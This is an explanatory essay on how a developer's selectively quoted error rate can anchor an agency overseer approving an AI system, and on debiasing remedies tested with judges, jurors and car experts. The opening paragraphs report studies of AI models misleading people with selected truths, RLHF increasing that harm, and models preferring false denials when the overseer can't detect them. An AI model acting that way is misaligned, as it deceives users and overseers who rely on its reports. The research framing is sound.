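In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers instructed a model to argue for conspiracy theories. When they restricted it to true claims, it emphasized suggestive facts and left out context, and its arguments still increased people's belief by 4.6 points on average. That increase was about two thirds smaller than without the restriction. Because the researchers told the model which side to take, the experiment shows that it can mislead with true statements, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

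Training may encourage the tendency. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied AI assistants that advised people in a simulated marketplace, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The estimated loss to users from answers that misled them with selected truths rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the paper's scale after the training. Selected truths were about as harmful as unverified claims before the training and significantly more harmful after it. The selected truths were not specifically numbers.

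Models may also conceal more when the reader can't catch them. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) had models play a stock trader who had acted on inside information and then had to answer a manager's question about it. A Gemma model's preference for a false denial was 33 percentage points stronger, and a Qwen model's 13 points stronger, when the manager did not already know the truth, even though the denial brought no financial benefit. A follow-up on the wording was inconclusive. Lying about a tip is also different from leaving out four accurate error rates, and a model trained to avoid false statements might be more willing to leave out the rates than to lie.

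To isolate the choice of numbers, researchers could give a model all five past error rates from the benefits example and ask for a summary that quotes only one. They could randomly vary whether a lenient limit would help the model achieve its goal and whether the overseer would also see the full list. If the model quoted the 7 percent rate more often when a lenient limit would help it and the overseer couldn't see the other rates, that would be evidence of strategic selection, even though every summary would be accurate.

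## Tested ways to reduce the pull of a chosen number

An agency worried that a developer will choose a flattering number for comparison can try to change how its overseers think, when they see that number, what other numbers they see with it, or who chooses it. Many experiments have tested the first approach, which takes few resources but leaves the developer free to quote whichever past rate it likes.

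### Warnings and prizes

The easiest remedy is to tell people about anchoring. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) reports that Wilson, Houston and colleagues warned participants that a number might distort their answers, and told them in which direction, but neither the warning nor a prize for the best estimate reduced anchoring. *Magic of Figures* also concludes that financial incentives and thorough information about anchoring usually fail to protect people. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* is more encouraging about debiasing methods in general, reporting smaller or no anchoring effects in studies that used them.

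An agency couldn't offer its overseers a prize for accuracy anyway, because nobody can look up the correct limit.

To correct for a number's influence, people have to know how far it has moved them and in which direction. Ignoring the number is right if it came from a wheel of fortune, but throws away information if it is true and relevant. In the earlier calculation with five past rates, an overseer who didn't discount the developer's figure would do slightly worse by ignoring it than by giving it a weight of 0.25, but much better than by giving it a weight of 0.5. A warning to ignore the figure could therefore help or hurt, depending on how much weight the overseer would otherwise give it.

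Too much suspicion can do as much harm as too little. The correct discount in that example was 2.3 points. If a warning led the overseer to subtract 5 points and then give the result a weight of 0.43, the expected squared error would be about 2.1, almost the same as with no discount and a weight of 0.5.

A warning can also fail because the number is true. An overseer who has been warned may check the 7 percent against the records, find that it is correct, and wrongly conclude that it isn't misleading.

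### Listing reasons against the number

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested a more specific instruction on 60 German car mechanics and dealers, most of whom had over ten years' experience. An experimenter posing as a customer brought a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to their workplaces and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He told some experts he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks and others about 5,000 marks, then asked what it was really worth. The researchers had invented both prices. Before answering, half of the experts heard that a friend of the customer thought the price was too high (or too low), and had to give reasons against the customer's price.

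| Price the customer mentioned | Average valuation without reasons | Average valuation after giving reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |

When the experts gave no reasons, the gap between the two groups' valuations was 47 percent of the gap between the prices, compared with 16 percent when they gave reasons. Each average comes from only 15 people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The friend's opinion could also explain some of the improvement, because it gave the experts a second view of the price.

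A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better valuations. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if the owner sold it to a dealer and 4,500 marks if someone bought it from one. Among experts who heard the high price, the average valuation was within that range when they gave no reasons and below it when they did. Judged by the same range, giving reasons did improve the valuations of experts who heard the low price.

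A second experiment shows more clearly how the method could overcorrect. Thirty-one students estimated the chance that Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. They first compared each chance with either 20 or 80 percent, which they were told had been picked at random. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and others listed none. The arguments shifted estimates in the direction they supported, and Mussweiler and colleagues found no sign that this depended on which number the students had seen.

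Students who saw 80 percent and then argued against the event gave estimates 0.26 standard deviations below average, while those who saw 20 percent and argued for the event were 0.12 above. This reversal of the usual anchoring effect could be chance, since each group had only about ten people, but we would also expect it if arguing simply pushed estimates away from the number. An overseer who has to produce three objections to a past error rate will probably find three, even if the rate is typical. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the method can distort a judgment that was already accurate.

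When the number is true, a better instruction might be to list reasons why it could be too high or too low to be representative. The overseer would then have to ask how many versions there were and whether the 7 percent version was an early prototype. These questions are useful only if someone has to answer them, because the overseer can't inspect four rates that the developer hasn't mentioned, whereas the car experts could inspect the Opel themselves.

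### Estimating first and seeing the number later

An agency can withhold the developer's number from the overseer until the overseer has written down a limit and the reasons for it. Rachlinski and colleagues, following a proposal by Judge Mark Bennett, similarly suggest that judges study the facts of a case and settle on a tentative sentence before consulting the official guidelines.

The closest tests are the experiments in which people guessed ages from photographs. Those who guessed before seeing an extreme suggestion were less affected by it than those who saw it first. The repeat appraisals of foreclosed houses also show how appraisers value a house when they don't know the contract price, though these appraisers also had different incentives.

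People who have committed themselves to an estimate may give good evidence too little weight. In the example with five past rates, this would increase the overseer's error only slightly. After discounting the figure correctly, the overseer should give it a weight of 0.43. Giving it only 0.27, the weight Yaniv's history students gave to advice, would raise the expected squared error from 0.76 to about 0.84, still far below the 1.33 for ignoring the number. The increase could be larger when the evidence is much better than the overseer's own estimate, as it was for many of the doctors who used an AI.

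The estimate also has to be independent, so it can't come from an overseer who heard the 7 percent at last month's briefing. For this reason, Rachlinski and colleagues recommend dividing tasks so that a judge who hears a settlement demand doesn't later decide the award. An agency could have one official check the developer's submission and another, who hasn't read it, draft the limit.

### What is lost by withholding a number

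Some courts withhold numbers permanently. American law forbids telling jurors about the damage cap in certain employment discrimination cases, and some jurisdictions stop lawyers from suggesting an amount. Rachlinski and colleagues consider withholding numbers promising but doubt that a court can keep out every influential number, since even the sentence in the previous case can affect the next one. Critics of secret caps argue that hiding the law from jurors undermines the jury's legitimacy.

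Jurors lose little evidence when a court hides a damage cap, but an overseer who never sees a past error rate loses useful information. Showing the overseer the rate only after they have recorded an estimate avoids most of this loss.

A rule that excludes numbers can also be used to select them. *Requesting Less, Winning More* (Shaw and Larson, 2026) describes American plaintiffs who drop their claims for medical expenses when the bills are small. The judge then rules that the bills are irrelevant, so the jury never hears the low figure and considers only harms such as pain and suffering. More often than not, the plaintiff wins a large award. These cases have no comparison group, and lawyers may use the tactic when they already have a strong case. Still, the bills are accurate, and the plaintiff benefits from a rule that keeps them out. If an agency excluded past error rates whenever a developer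 called them outdated, the developer could use that rule to keep out the low error rates of its best earlier versions.

### Adding an opposing number

Courts usually hear from an opposing side, which can respond with its own number. ALFA International's *Combatting Jury Anchoring*, written for defense lawyers, lists failure to offer an alternative amount as one reason for high verdicts. The experimental evidence that offering one helps is mixed.

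Bystranowski and colleagues compared studies with and without an opposing number. In studies that compared people who saw a number with people who saw none, the average effect was 0.40 standard deviations with an opposing number and 0.63 without. In studies that compared a high number with a low one, the effect was larger with an opposing number (1.18 versus 0.84), but that difference was not statistically significant.

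Both patterns could be real. Suppose a plaintiff asks some jurors for $1 million and others for $5 million, and the defendant always suggests $100,000. The defendant's number may lower both groups' awards by the same amount. That would offset some of the plaintiff's influence, but the gap between the groups would stay the same, so a plaintiff would still gain by asking for more.

Stein and Drouin compared ignoring a number, identifying it and countering it. According to figures in Bystranowski and colleagues, awards after high and low numbers differed by 0.25 standard deviations in the "ignore" condition, 0.21 in "identify" and 0.76 in "counter". Countering looks like the worst response, but each comparison had only about 120 people, and the differences between conditions fall just short of statistical significance.

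John Campbell and colleagues tested ways to respond to a plaintiff's demand in a simulated medical malpractice trial. The plaintiff asked for either $250,000 or $5 million for harms such as pain and suffering. The defendant suggested an award of at most $50,000, attacked the demand as outrageous, or didn't respond to it. The researchers invented all of these figures, and mock jurors heard them as requests from interested parties. Some responses worked better than others against the $250,000 demand, but none was effective against the $5 million demand.

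Defense lawyers often worry that suggesting any amount will sound like an admission of fault. Rachlinski and colleagues, citing an early version of Campbell's study, say that an opposing number might reduce anchoring but make jurors more likely to find the defendant liable. The published results gave weaker support for the reduction in anchoring, and suggesting $50,000 didn't make jurors more likely to find the defendant liable.

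An opponent's number can also be influenced by the first number. Rachlinski and colleagues mention a study suggesting that defense lawyers who speak after the prosecutor move their recommendations toward the prosecutor's. If an agency invites a group that represents benefit applicants to propose a limit, the group should submit its figure before it sees the developer's. It would also need access to the developer's records, because without them its alternative to the 7 percent would be a guess.

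### Showing several comparators

Rachlinski and colleagues tried giving judges a better sense of what awards are normal. They asked 242 Ohio judges how much to award a teacher who had lost his right arm when a delivery truck hit him. The teacher mentioned seeing a similar victim on a television court show. Depending on the version, that victim had received $150,000, $10 million or an unstated amount. Half the judges also read about three awards that courts had reportedly upheld on appeal: $214,000 for a lost thumb, $1.05 million for an amputated leg and back pain, and $11 million for quadriplegia with severe brain damage. The table shows the median awards of the 226 judges who gave one.

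| Award on television | Without the three cases | With the three cases |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| No amount | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $10 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Reading the three cases halved the gap between the median awards of judges who heard a high television amount and those who heard a low one, from $500,000 to $250,000. But the gap between the average awards barely changed, from $742,000 to $762,000. Reading the cases also raised awards overall. Among judges who heard no television amount, the average rose from about $1.28 million to $1.83 million. One of the three cases involved far worse injuries and a far larger award, which may have raised the judges' idea of a normal award.

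The comparison numbers an agency adds can therefore mislead too, as deliberately slanted past awards did in Bavli and Mozer's jury experiments. But *From Meaning to Money* found that meaningful reference numbers helped mock jurors choose damages. Jurors who were better with numbers did not give larger, smaller or more consistent awards, and they found it harder to settle on an exact amount. Hiring more numerate overseers may therefore not remove the need to give them useful comparisons.

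The average award in cases of the same type is one such number. Bystranowski and colleagues recommend giving it to decision-makers, in a passage that Palo Alto University quotes, but they also say that data on debiasing methods are too scarce to base policy on. Someone must still choose between the mean and the median, which can differ. The developer's five rates have a mean of 3 percent and a median of 2 percent, because the 7 percent version raises the mean.

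Showing all five rates avoids that choice and removes the need to guess how selectively the developer chose its figure. The agency then has to define what counts as a version and verify that the list is complete. Otherwise the developer could test ten versions, call five of them experiments, and report only the other five rates.

### Deciding before the results are known

An agency can take the choice of comparator away from the developer instead of correcting for it. It could publish a rule for picking the comparator, let a neutral body pick it, or set an absolute limit before anyone has tested the new system.

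Rachlinski and colleagues think the only reliable solution for courts may be fairly strict sentencing guidelines and fixed schedules of damages. They didn't test this proposal, and they recognize that it would leave less room to treat cases individually. Guidelines can also anchor judges, and how much they constrain judges depends partly on whether they are binding. After the US federal guidelines became advisory, judges in some circuits stayed within the recommended range in over 70 percent of cases, but in others in only 35 percent.

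The proposal that investment funds compare past returns only with the index they cited at the time is also untested, but it follows directly from how funds choose flattering indexes. There is practical experience with a similar rule in drug trials, where investigators normally set the comparator and the margin in advance. This prevents them from picking a comparator after seeing the result, though they can still pick a weak one at the start.

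A neutral body would help with that if it has no reason to please the developer and can see all the records. But the property appraisers were also supposed to be independent, so an agency should be wary of letting the developer hire the body that picks the comparator or decide whether to rehire it.

Rules can also create opportunities for manipulation. Suppose the agency uses the median rate of all past versions, which is 2 percent for the developer's five. The developer could raise the median to 4.75 percent by briefly releasing three more versions that each wrongly reject 7 percent of valid applications. Weighting each version by the number of applications it handled would make this much harder.

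The agency can set an absolute limit without using the developer's past rates or any other comparator. If it receives a million valid applications a year and its appeals office can correct at most 20,000 wrongful rejections in that time, it might set the limit at 2 percent. But it may find that no system can meet the limit, or that every system can do so easily.

Fixed limits become outdated, as fixed comparators do in drug trials. If typical error rates fall to 0.5 percent in three years, a system could meet a 2 percent limit while making almost four times as many errors as its rivals. The task can also become harder, for example after a change in the law on disability benefits. The agency could schedule a review every year and finish it before seeing results for any system awaiting approval. If it revises the limit whenever a developer complains, developers with poor results will have an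 incentive to complain.

### The four remedies applied to one overseer

In the running example, the 7 percent figure raised the overseer's limit from 2 to 4 percent, so the newest version passes with its 3 percent rate.

Having the overseer list reasons why 7 percent might be unrepresentative could reduce the weight the overseer gives it. If the reduction is as large as in the car study, the weight falls from 40 to about 14 percent and the limit falls to 2.7 percent, but the overseer still doesn't know about the other four versions.

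**Changing when the overseer sees the number.** The overseer records the 2 percent limit and the reasons for it before opening the developer's report. If the overseer then gives the report the same 27 percent weight that the history students gave to advice, the limit rises to about 3.4 percent. The file shows that the report raised the limit by 1.4 points, so a supervisor can ask why.

**Changing which numbers the overseer sees.** A group representing applicants finds the 1.5 percent version and quotes that rate. If the overseer moves 40 percent of the way from the original limit of 2 percent toward the average of 7 and 1.5 percent, the new limit is 2.9 percent. The 1.5 percent rate can't fully offset the 7 percent rate because it is much closer to the original limit. If the overseer instead sees all five rates and moves toward their median, the limit stays at 2 percent.

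**The agency can choose the reference number instead of the developer.** Here, it has already published a 2 percent limit and a rule for comparing new versions with the median of earlier ones. The developer can still mention the 7 percent version, but the limit doesn't change. The official comparison is now between 3 percent and 2 percent, so the new version looks worse than its predecessors instead of better.

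| Remedy | Limit | Does the 3 percent version pass? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | Yes |
| Listing reasons | 2.7% | No |
| Recording an estimate first | 3.4% | Yes |
| Adding the 1.5 percent rate | 2.9% | No |
| Showing all five rates | 2.0% | No |
| Setting the limit in advance | 2.0% | No |

The weights come from studies of used cars and historical dates, so the table doesn't rank the remedies. An agency can combine remedies, for example by asking for an independent estimate and then showing all five rates.

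A stricter limit can leave applicants worse off. Suppose the agency now uses the 7 percent version. If the overseer turns down the new version because it misses a 2 percent limit, the agency will keep using a system that wrongly rejects more than twice as many people. The overseer needs the 7 percent figure to decide whether to replace the current system in the meantime, even though it is a poor guide to what limit the agency should set.
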